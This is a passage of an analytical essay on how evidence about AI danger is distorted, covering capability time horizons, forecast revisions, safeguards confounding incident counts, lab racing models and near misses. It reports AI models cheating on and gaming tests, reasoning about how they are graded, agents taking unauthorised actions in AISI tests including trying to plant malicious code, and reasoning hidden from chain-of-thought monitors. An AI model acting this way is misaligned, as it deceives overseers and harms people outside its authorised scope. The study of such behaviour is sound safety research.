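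The new tests also included tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but this is harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

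Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the published horizons are misleading for this reason. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than in METR's tests. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that its models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest. This is a good reason to expect that automating research will take longer than the charts imply. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a computer can easily check whether an attack has worked, so models can train on them intensively.

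Two of the measurements may be evidence about danger as well as timing. The first is GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon. If the model cheated often enough to change it 24-fold, its developer hadn't made it follow the rules of a test, which is a problem of control rather than ability. The second is how well a model can reason without writing out its steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon for such reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this test is also close to its ceiling. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Developers who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning will miss more if it can do more without writing anything down, so an unexpected gain here can make a model more dangerous at the same level of ability.

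### How forecasters have revised their dates

The AI Futures Project has published its forecast revisions in unusual detail. It became known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year, but later pushed its forecasts to later dates. At the start of 2026, its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a median of late 2029 for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median to mid-2028. Time horizons had kept growing fast with newer models, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80 percent success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

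This last change shows how loosely a measurement can constrain a forecast. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, and the cut reflects a judgement about what the horizon means. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but their dates moved only slightly earlier.

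A much larger revision followed in November, after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. It also warned that the real improvement may be smaller because its estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check.

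Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had estimated a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

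How far METR's report should move somebody depends on what they already believed. If we treat the range from 1.3 to 3 as a 90 percent interval around 2 on a logarithmic scale, the report's result is about 7.5 times as likely if the true acceleration is 2 as it is if the true acceleration is 1.2. A person who thought these two equally likely should now give the higher figure a probability of 88 percent. But if the alternative is 1.5, the factor is only about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier.

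Mowshowitz was therefore surprised that so many people were surprised. He thinks that a major revision after the report was probably wise but reveals an earlier mistake. That seems fair for people who had ignored Anthropic's figures. An outside check did give new evidence to those who doubted a company's claims about itself, but a large revision still means that they had thought the claims quite likely to be wrong. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the speed-up had also had a less than 4 percent chance, and the project's forecasters are now looking for errors in the model. That is sensible, because such an unlikely result could mean either bad luck or a bad model.

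The report is evidence about when a system will arrive much more than about how dangerous it will be once it exists. Anthropic's developing models twice as fast doesn't justify doubling an estimate of that danger, unless the lost time for safety research does. The expected dates could also move later again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and warns that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year is as bad as one that assumes they can't. To avoid both mistakes, a funder would bring some spending forward to 2027 and keep enough to continue if the systems arrive later.

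## Do developers' own choices distort the evidence?

Developers shape most of the evidence that other people use to judge their systems. They choose the safeguards, decide which failures to disclose, and sometimes train their models on material that resembles the safety tests. Because precautions affect the number of incidents, that number doesn't measure the danger directly, a problem statisticians call confounding.

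### Four factors behind one number

Over any period, the expected number of recorded incidents is

danger × exposure × share let through × share reported.

Danger here means the number of harmful events that one unit of exposure would cause if nobody took precautions. The share let through is the fraction of those events that happen despite precautions, and the share reported is the fraction of actual incidents that are recorded.

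Suppose that every incident becomes public, and that a system's danger is the average number of incidents it would cause in a year of use without safeguards. A system with a danger of 10 whose safeguards let through 10 percent of incidents causes one a year on average, as does a system with a danger of 1 and no safeguards. Their records will look alike however long anyone watches, but if the first system's safeguards failed, it would cause ten times as many incidents as the second.

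A year without incidents can even be evidence that a system is more dangerous. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to cause an average of 10 incidents a year or 1 if it has no safeguards. The observer also knows that the developer would notice the greater danger and install safeguards that let through only 5 percent of incidents, but would install none on the safer system. The dangerous system would then cause an average of 0.5 incidents a year and the safer one 1. The probability of a year without incidents is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, for the dangerous system and e^(−1), or 0.37, for the safer one. Such a year therefore raises the observer's belief that the system is the dangerous one from 50 to 62 percent, while a year with one incident lowers it to 45 percent.

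A second person who started with the same belief but forgot about the safeguards would expect ten incidents a year from the dangerous system. The chance of seeing none would be e^(−10), about one in 22,000, so after the same quiet year this person would put the probability of danger at 0.012 percent.

Whether a quiet year is reassuring depends on how much developers strengthen safeguards when a system is more dangerous. In this example, a quiet year is good news if the dangerous system's safeguards let through more than 10 percent, and bad news if they let through less. It is realistic to expect developers to respond to danger to some degree. OpenAI writes that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Even if cyber incidents had stayed level across those launches, the danger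 could have been rising as fast as the safeguards improved.

### Who can correct for precautions

A developer can account for its safeguards' effect on the evidence if it knows what share of the danger they let through. Suppose that share is 5 percent at every level of danger. Danger levels of 10 and 1 would then lead to an average of 0.5 and 0.05 incidents a year. If the developer initially considers the two levels equally likely, a year without incidents lowers the probability of the higher level from 50 to 39 percent, while a year with one incident raises it to 86 percent. The evidence again points in the usual direction because the share let through no longer depends on which level is correct.

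Suppose the developer doesn't know whether its safeguards work. It thinks they let through either 10 percent of incidents or all of them, with equal probability. If incidents average ten a year, the danger must be 10, and if they average one every ten years, it must be 1. But if they average one a year, a danger of 10 with good safeguards would produce that rate just as well as a danger of 1 with useless ones. The developer's belief then stays at 50 percent even after a century of data, and only separate evidence about the safeguards can resolve the question.

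A developer may choose its safeguards after seeing private test results, so the choice itself is evidence for an outsider. Suppose that developers install the strict safeguards, which let through 5 percent, 90 percent of the time when the danger is 10 and 20 percent of the time when it is 1. Learning that a developer has installed them multiplies the odds of the higher danger by 4.5, which raises an outsider's belief in it from 50 to 82 percent. A quiet year afterwards lowers that belief only to 74 percent. The outsider ends up more worried about the underlying system than at the start, even though the safeguards have made it safer to use.

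If the developer installed the same safeguards because a law required them, the outsider could infer nothing about the danger from that choice, and their belief after the quiet year should be 39 percent. So outsiders need to know a developer's reasons as well as its actions. Developers may not publish their reasons, and rivals may not believe them if they do.

### What precaution costs in evidence

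Precaution also reduces how much anyone can learn. Let d be the danger, E the exposure, q the share let through and r the share reported, so that the expected number of recorded incidents is dEqr. If incidents happen independently, the variance of the count is also dEqr. The natural estimate of the danger is the count divided by Eqr, and the variance of this estimate is

dEqr/(Eqr)² = d/(Eqr).

The precision of the estimate (1 divided by its variance) is Eqr/d, so it is proportional to q. Safeguards that let through 5 percent therefore leave a twentieth of the information about the danger, and making up the loss takes twenty times as much exposure.

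For example, if a system would cause 100 recorded incidents a year without safeguards, one year of unsafeguarded data would let an analyst estimate the danger to within about 10 percent. With safeguards known to let through 5 percent of incidents, the system causes about five a year, and the typical error rises to 45 percent. Years without incidents also become weaker evidence of safety. It takes twenty such years with the safeguards to give as much evidence as one without them against the possibility that the unsafeguarded system would cause 10 recorded incidents a year.

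This loss of evidence is a reason to be slow to relax safeguards after a long period with few incidents. It doesn't justify weakening them, because preventing 95 incidents is usually worth far more than a better estimate. Developers can also avoid some of the loss. A filter that blocks and logs an attempted attack preserves the evidence, whereas a restriction that keeps anyone from trying leaves no attempts to count.

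Logs of blocked attempts are also biased, because developers that look harder find more. Trout and colleagues compare OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports, which grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, with its daily messages, which grew 5.8-fold. The rate per message therefore fell by only about an eighth, but they suggest that investment in detection may be hiding a larger drop in violations per message. For instance, if OpenAI had caught half of all violations in 2024 and three quarters in 2025, the true rate would have fallen by about 40 percent.

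### What the incident counts measure

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford's AI Index, in which the count of AI incidents rose about 55 percent a year, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They read the rise as a sign that deployment is growing faster than the capacity to check that systems are safe. They may be right, but the counts alone can't establish it, because they don't account for growth in use. The usage index built by Trout and colleagues grew about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025. Dividing the Stanford counts by that index implies that incidents per unit of use fell by about 87 percent.

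Two research groups with several members in common have tried to separate the causes. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that raw counts combine how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, how much exposure there is, and how readily people notice and report incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start from the same three factors. To judge future systems, the frequency of harm has to be split further, into the danger and the share of it that precautions let through. Mengesha and colleagues partly recognise this. Where use is growing and harm per use is falling, they infer that safeguards are probably working, and they warn that the trend could reverse if those safeguards failed.

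Reporting alone can greatly change a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched a news-based database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they counted as between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 entries were about individuals and three were about safety tests, so almost all of the total came from three entries that each summarised many cases. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The counts therefore don't show that the harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

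Publicity can also lead to more reports. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, which called fraud with deepfakes a "default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Coverage like this makes journalists and victims more likely to report the next case, whether or not fraud has become more common.

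Self-driving cars offer a rare check on the news-based record of incidents, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and records the miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the news-based record, which held 75 incidents over more than ten years and none in 57 percent of months. Incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. They concluded that statistical models can't determine the level of risk from such records on their own, and recommended that expert panels interpret them. The delay alone would be a serious problem for AI agents. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every four months, a policy that waits for the news record responds to systems more than one doubling behind those in use.

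Trout and colleagues tested how far their finding, an 80 percent fall in incidents per unit of use from 2023 to 2025, depended on their choice of data. Leaving out any one source put the 2025 rate at between 11 and 31 percent of its 2023 level. Leaving out both news reports and lawsuits made the rate rise sharply, but they attribute this partly to missing data for 2023. These checks can't detect a bias that most of the sources share. Trout and colleagues suspect that newspapers increasingly ignore AI failures as AI becomes routine, and businesses have always had reasons to keep quiet about their own. If the share of incidents reported had halved, incidents per unit of use would still have fallen by about 60 percent. That share would need to have fallen by 80 percent to explain the whole change, which seems too much, so systems in use have probably become safer. It is still unknown whether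 the systems themselves are less dangerous or only better guarded.

That distinction affects where the money should go. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide expected loss into the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure gets past human and technical controls, and the average harm if it does. They apply this to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. Assuming a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90 percent chance of a failure getting past controls, they infer a 98 percent chance of failure.

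This inference treats one actual loss as if it were the average loss. Even if that loss were average, it would give only the product of the two probabilities, 0.88, so we couldn't tell whether the software or the controls were weaker. Srivastava and Sah do identify the relevant bias in larger datasets. If companies test their most automated systems more thoroughly, a comparison between systems will understate how much automation adds to the risk.

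### Clean records and bad incentives

When precautions work, the harm they prevent doesn't appear in any record, so people may conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox. In the earlier example, the simple spending rule recommends spending 15.9 percent of a year's income, which lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.042 percent. If a new finance minister mistook 0.042 percent for the risk without any spending, the same rule would recommend spending nothing.

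The result is the same for any higher starting risk, because the rule always brings the risk down to the same level. If the protection lasts only as long as the spending, the minister's cut returns the risk to 1 percent. A budget should therefore depend on an estimate of the risk without precautions, which is the figure hardest to get from ordinary incident records.

Liability can make the record still less informative. Trout and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to increase punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the catastrophe it could have become. The aim is sensible, because a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, which limits how well the threat of liability afterwards deters it. But larger damages also give developers more reason to hide small failures. Suppose that admitting a failure costs a developer 10 in damages, and that a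 hidden failure has a 20 percent chance of coming to light. Honesty is then cheaper only if a developer caught hiding a failure pays a penalty of more than 40 on top of the damages. If a court raises the damages to 100, that penalty has to exceed 400.

Even a developer that hides nothing may spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Suppose it can afford either a patch that prevents 90 percent of small failures and no catastrophes, or slower work that prevents half of both. If it expects to pay damages only for small failures, it will buy the patch. Incidents then fall by 90 percent while the chance of catastrophe stays the same, and the public loses incidents that might have warned it of the danger. Courts could reserve the extra damages for failures whose remedies would also make a catastrophe less likely, but they would need to know how small failures relate to large ones, which hardly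 anyone knows.

Training against a safety test similarly weakens its results as evidence. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and passes 95 percent of safe ones. If a developer starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 50 percent to about 10 percent. Then suppose the developer trains its models on similar questions until 80 percent of dangerous models and 99 percent of safe ones pass. A pass now lowers the probability only to about 45 percent. The training may also have removed some of the danger, but to find out, the developer needs a new test that had no influence on the training.

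Models may also recognise a test and adapt to it without any such training. In its published notes on testing its Astra model, OpenAI uses the term metagaming for when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. In the worst cases, the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's intended meaning. OpenAI measures metagaming only when the model writes it down, so training that discouraged such remarks could improve the score without changing the behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

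Developers and outside testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results may be correct, since a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one. Still, someone who had seen only the developer's tests would have been too confident in Astra's safety. Regulators should therefore give more weight to tests that the developer neither designed nor saw in advance.

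### A pause that happens and a pause that somebody imposes

Precaution also distorts forecasts. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of AI is dangerous. If it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent without a pause in development and 15 percent with one. If it isn't, there will be no catastrophe. After private tests, developers pause 80 percent of the time if the systems are dangerous and 10 percent of the time if they are safe.

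| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Developers choose to pause | 10% |
| Developers choose not to pause | 1.6% |
| A government imposes a pause whatever the tests show | 3% |
| A government prevents any pause | 6% |

Pausing halves the risk of catastrophe, from 6 percent to 3 percent. But developers mostly pause when they have found something alarming, so catastrophes are about six times as common after a voluntary pause (10 percent) as without one (1.6 percent). A forecaster asked for the chance of a catastrophe given that a developer pauses should answer 10 percent. A government deciding whether to impose a pause needs to compare the 3 percent risk with a pause to the 6 percent risk without one. If it used the forecaster's figures instead, it would reject a policy that halves the risk.

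The same difficulty has led to a long argument about prediction markets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, in which governments make decisions using markets where people bet on the outcome of each option and get their money back if the government chooses something else. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a counterexample with seven equally likely states of the world. The winner of an American election has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack, which is 2/7 either way. But a foreign leader's hold on power is related to both the election result and the attack, so the chance is 1/3 in the states where one candidate wins and 1/4 in the states where the other wins. Voters who followed the market would choose the second candidate for no good reason.

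The blogger Dynomight made the objection more precise with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. If the truth about coin B will come out before the market closes, a bet on B carries almost no risk, because bettors win if B always lands heads and get a refund if it always lands tails. When somebody actually ran this market, people bid far more for B than for A, although A was more likely to land heads. The prices became correct only by the time the market closed.

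In another version, the bias lasts until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market settles at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal the truth about coin B. A fair price for B is then about 74 cents. A trick coin with only a 45 percent chance of being the good kind would be worth 62 cents, so the market would wrongly choose it over a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time.

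In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices but denies that the flaw is fundamental. The bias arises only when new information arrives after prices form and before the decision is made. He would avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the timing of the decision just before it is made. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a separate market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. Making decisions at random would also remove the bias.

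Hanson seems right about the logic, and Dynomight about most existing forecasts. A question such as "if developers pause before 2029, will there be a catastrophe?" has the order Hanson warns against, since developers will see private test results between the forecast and the pause. His remedies also require a lot of AI companies, which would have to let staff trade on confidential safety results or share those results with the forecasters. The other obvious remedy is a separate forecast for each combination of confounding factors, which soon becomes unmanageable. Ten factors with two values each would need 1,024 forecasts for every option.

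An easier improvement is to ask forecasters to estimate the chance of a catastrophe if a government imposes a pause on a fixed date for reasons unrelated to any test result. Nobody could settle bets on this question unless the government sometimes imposed such a pause, so forecasters would lack the incentive for accuracy that a market provides, but their forecasts would at least be about the effect of the policy.

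### How to get better evidence

Mandatory reporting would raise the share of incidents reported, one of the factors in the incident equation, and make it steadier. According to Mengesha and colleagues, existing reporting duties were narrow as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents that involve high-risk systems or the most powerful general-purpose models, but the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York apply only to a few developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on NASA's database for aviation. Anonymity would also weaken the incentive to hide small failures.

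A new reporting law would make the record look worse at first. If the share of incidents reported rose from 20 to 80 percent, the count would quadruple with no change in the danger. If a policy required new restrictions whenever reported incidents doubled, the law alone would trigger them. Anyone who sets a response in advance should therefore tie it to the rate of incidents under a stable reporting rule, and reset the baseline when the rule changes.

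Exposure is easier to measure, because developers already know how much people use their systems, but outsiders have to rely on indirect measures. Abraham and colleagues estimated the spread of deepfake software from the number of users who had bookmarked it on a code-sharing site. Trout and colleagues' usage index grew 19-fold over two years, but it would have grown 15-fold without Gemini's user numbers and 34-fold without ChatGPT's. Developers could remove much of this uncertainty with little effort by publishing the number of tasks that agents carry out, broken down by type.

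To measure a safeguard's effect, a developer can introduce it for a random half of its users, or in a random order across regions. Suppose the protected half has 5 incidents per million users and the other half has 50. The safeguard then lets through about 10 percent of the incidents that would otherwise occur. This estimate doesn't depend on knowing the true level of danger, and it holds even if people report only a fraction of incidents, as long as both halves report the same fraction. If the developer instead protects its riskiest users first, differences between the groups will confound the comparison.

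Such trials need a fair number of incidents. If a safeguard halves the rate and the two groups have 20 and 10 incidents, the difference is less than twice its standard error. With 80 and 40, it is more than three and a half times its standard error. These trials are therefore suitable for testing safeguards against fraud, bad advice and minor security failures. Nobody should withhold a safeguard against a catastrophe from half the world in order to measure its effect. Even a successful trial on small failures may reveal little about large ones.

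For the most serious dangers, the best available method is to remove the safeguards in a test and let through everything the model attempts. AISI does this as a matter of course. OpenAI confirms that AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity in order to measure the underlying capability of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) breaks down by model the July tests in which agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs:

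| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The nine runs with Mythos 5 aren't nine independent pieces of evidence, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. But the runs still provide evidence about danger that records of public use could not, since public versions of the models have the filters switched on. AISI found no sign of similar behaviour outside testing, which we would expect either if the filters work or if such behaviour is rare in ordinary tasks.

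AISI found no resulting real-world harm either. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. Human review helps determine the share let through in the equation, so the lack of harm is evidence more about human vigilance than about the agent. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

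The results overstate the danger in some respects. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task without exceeding its limits, although agents also broke the limits in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. For these reasons, multiplying the rate in the table by the number of agents in use would not reliably predict the number of incidents.

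Other features of a test can make a model look safer than it is. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a low limit hides danger just as a safeguard does. AISI also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It now restricts access more tightly and monitors tests as they run. Monitoring takes away little evidence, but every restriction on what an agent can reach limits what the test can reveal. A fully simulated internet would avoid most of that loss if the agents couldn't tell it from the real one.

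## Can a decision-maker with rivals act on the evidence?

A laboratory with rivals can read the evidence correctly and still carry on as before. Suppose it would lose 2 by pausing, but would avoid a loss of 20 if its next system is dangerous. With no rivals, it should pause if the chance of danger is above 10 percent. If a rival keeps going, the laboratory would also lose a lead worth 6 by pausing, and would avoid only half of the loss of 20, because the rival may build the dangerous system instead. It should then pause only if the chance of danger is above 8/10, or 80 percent. A test result with a Bayes factor of 10 might raise its belief from 5 to 34 percent, and it would still not pause. If the rival held the same belief, both would be better off pausing together, since neither would fall behind the other.

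### Warnings that a rival doubts

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act. As a result, even compelling warnings don't produce joint action, a situation the author calls a hysteresis trap.

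Sharing a warning may not solve the problem, because a laboratory gains when its rival slows down and so has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the test above gives an alarming result 50 percent of the time if the danger is real and 5 percent if it isn't. A rival that trusts the report should also raise its belief in the danger from 5 to 34 percent. But if the rival thinks the laboratory would report a reassuring result as alarming 40 percent of the time, the chance of an alarming report is 70 percent if the danger is real and 43 percent if it isn't. The Bayes factor falls to 1.6 and the rival's belief rises only to 8 percent, which is too low to justify even a joint pause.

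In the model, a warning is most credible to a rival that could almost verify it on its own. This makes it hard for the leading laboratory to convince its rivals, since it is likely to see a new danger well before anyone else can check. Outside testers with access to several laboratories could help, provided all the laboratories trust them.

### How far rivals push a shared danger

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how dangerous a technology has to become before rivals stop developing it. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has advanced, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only development creates this risk, so once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they continue to earn money from what they have built.

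If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race must end between two points. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would stay where it was. At the upper limit, the hazard equals the rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it alone moved ahead.

In one of their examples, the firms share a market according to how advanced each one is. With values from the range that Fudenberg and Koh plot, and years as the unit of time, profits grow at a rate of 30 percent a year if both firms advance and 80 percent if only one pulls ahead from a tie. The hazard grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. Their formulas then give the following stopping times and total chances of disaster:

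| | Hazard starts at 20% a year | Hazard starts at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that can agree on a date | 1.0 years, 22% | Stop at once, 0% |
| Rivals, earliest possible end | 1.9 years, 44% | 0.9 years, 36% |
| Rivals, latest possible end | 3.5 years, 78% | 1.7 years, 63% |

Competition makes firms respond too little to evidence of danger. When evidence doubles the estimated hazard, rivals stop sooner than they otherwise would, but only after accepting at least a 36 percent chance of disaster. With the same evidence, firms that could agree on a stopping date would stop immediately.

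These limits change when news that a firm has stopped arrives late. If the news is slow enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this can happen only if news takes more than 15 years on average, because the hazard is so high that a continuing race would last only about a year. Lack of trust is a bigger obstacle in that example. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop at all. They can still plan to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years. If it arrives sooner, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so the plan fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about seven months. Slightly better monitoring could therefore make cooperation harder.

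Firms that can slow down and speed up again may do better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which there is no danger as long as capability stays at or below a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. If the hazard above the threshold is low, the only equilibrium of the simple kind the paper studies is for both firms to race. If the hazard is high, both firms keep pace with the threshold, and in between either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress makes keeping pace easier to sustain but never rules out a race. Cooperation is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

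The firms in this model care only about profits, so they tolerate great danger. Suppose profits grow by 30 percent a year when both firms race, safety improves at half the speed of a race, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Both firms then do better by racing than by keeping pace, unless the hazard exceeds 15 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to cooperate.

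Gan's full-speed scenario, with 18 months of development and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, represents three laboratories racing. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, development would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. He attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest to each laboratory counting only its own share of the danger it creates.

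The contest's importance in these results comes partly from how Gan builds the model. He assumes that laboratories devote half of their computing power to capability research, then sets the contest's reward for speed at the level that produces this share. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains an average of 44 percent of the gap instead of 65. If that risk is below about 12 percent, no reward for speed produces the assumed share. The model is therefore better at showing what would follow from a strong contest than at showing that one exists.

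Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published everything it learned about improving capability, because none could get ahead. Real open-source releases come late, leave out some of the research, and help foreign rivals.

### An experiment with a race

People don't necessarily behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's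 currency, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could lose everything they had earned, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set this maximum at 60 percent for some pairs and 90 percent for others, and later added a group with 10 percent. They had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. People's willingness to take risks in a separate task didn't predict their choices either.

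The two groups could face much more similar risks than their labels suggest, so this result doesn't show that people ignore danger. A player who chose Unsafe only once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win the race, with a 6.7 percent risk of a setback in one group and 10 percent in the other. Taking a little risk to win was a good strategy in both groups, since that player would earn an average of 103 or 99 units, compared with 59 for each player if both always chose Safe.

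In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the clearest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was only just significant in one full statistical model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). If only the participant had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice.

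Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each move depends on everything that came before. Their game also leaves out the most important feature of an AI catastrophe, that one company's risk can fall on everyone. An experiment like this can show that ordinary people tend to match a rival's risk-taking even when it could cost them their winnings, but not how strongly a board would do the same with billions of dollars at stake, regulators watching and months to decide.

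### Near misses that reassure people

Even without a rival, people can draw the wrong conclusion from a narrow escape. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge space mission managers who had all made the same decisions. People rated a manager whose mission had survived through luck about as highly as one whose mission had succeeded, and higher than one whose mission had failed. In another experiment, people who controlled a simulated Mars rover were more willing to drive through a storm if they knew about earlier near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people instead became more cautious when the near miss made clear how close it had come to disaster.

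Suppose that on an alarming view, agents have a 30 percent chance of escaping from a test each year, and a third of escapes cause serious harm. On a calmer view, the chance of an escape is 5 percent, and one in thirty escapes causes serious harm. An escape that does no serious harm is then 4.1 times as likely on the alarming view, so by Bayes' rule it should raise a 20 percent belief in that view to 51 percent. Someone who considers only the lack of serious harm, and ignores the escape itself, would mistakenly lower that belief to 15 percent.

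One dispute about AI risk concerns "warning shots", events that do limited harm but might persuade people to act against a much larger danger. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, argues that a warning must pass eight tests. It must happen, leave time for a response, and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and respond by opposing further development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready. If a warning had an independent 80 percent chance of passing each test, it would have only a 17 percent chance of passing them all. The chances aren't independent, since a large enough disaster would probably be vivid, sudden and unexpected at once, so the true figure could be much higher.

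Pandemics are a difficult case for the essay's criteria. Nobody has settled where Covid came from, and proving that AI helped somebody make a virus might be even harder. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop medicines. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but companies can argue that defenders need the same capabilities. How much an attack disrupts daily life may matter more than its technical sophistication. The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack led to petrol queues and White House involvement, while attacks that cut power in Ukraine got little attention outside the security community.

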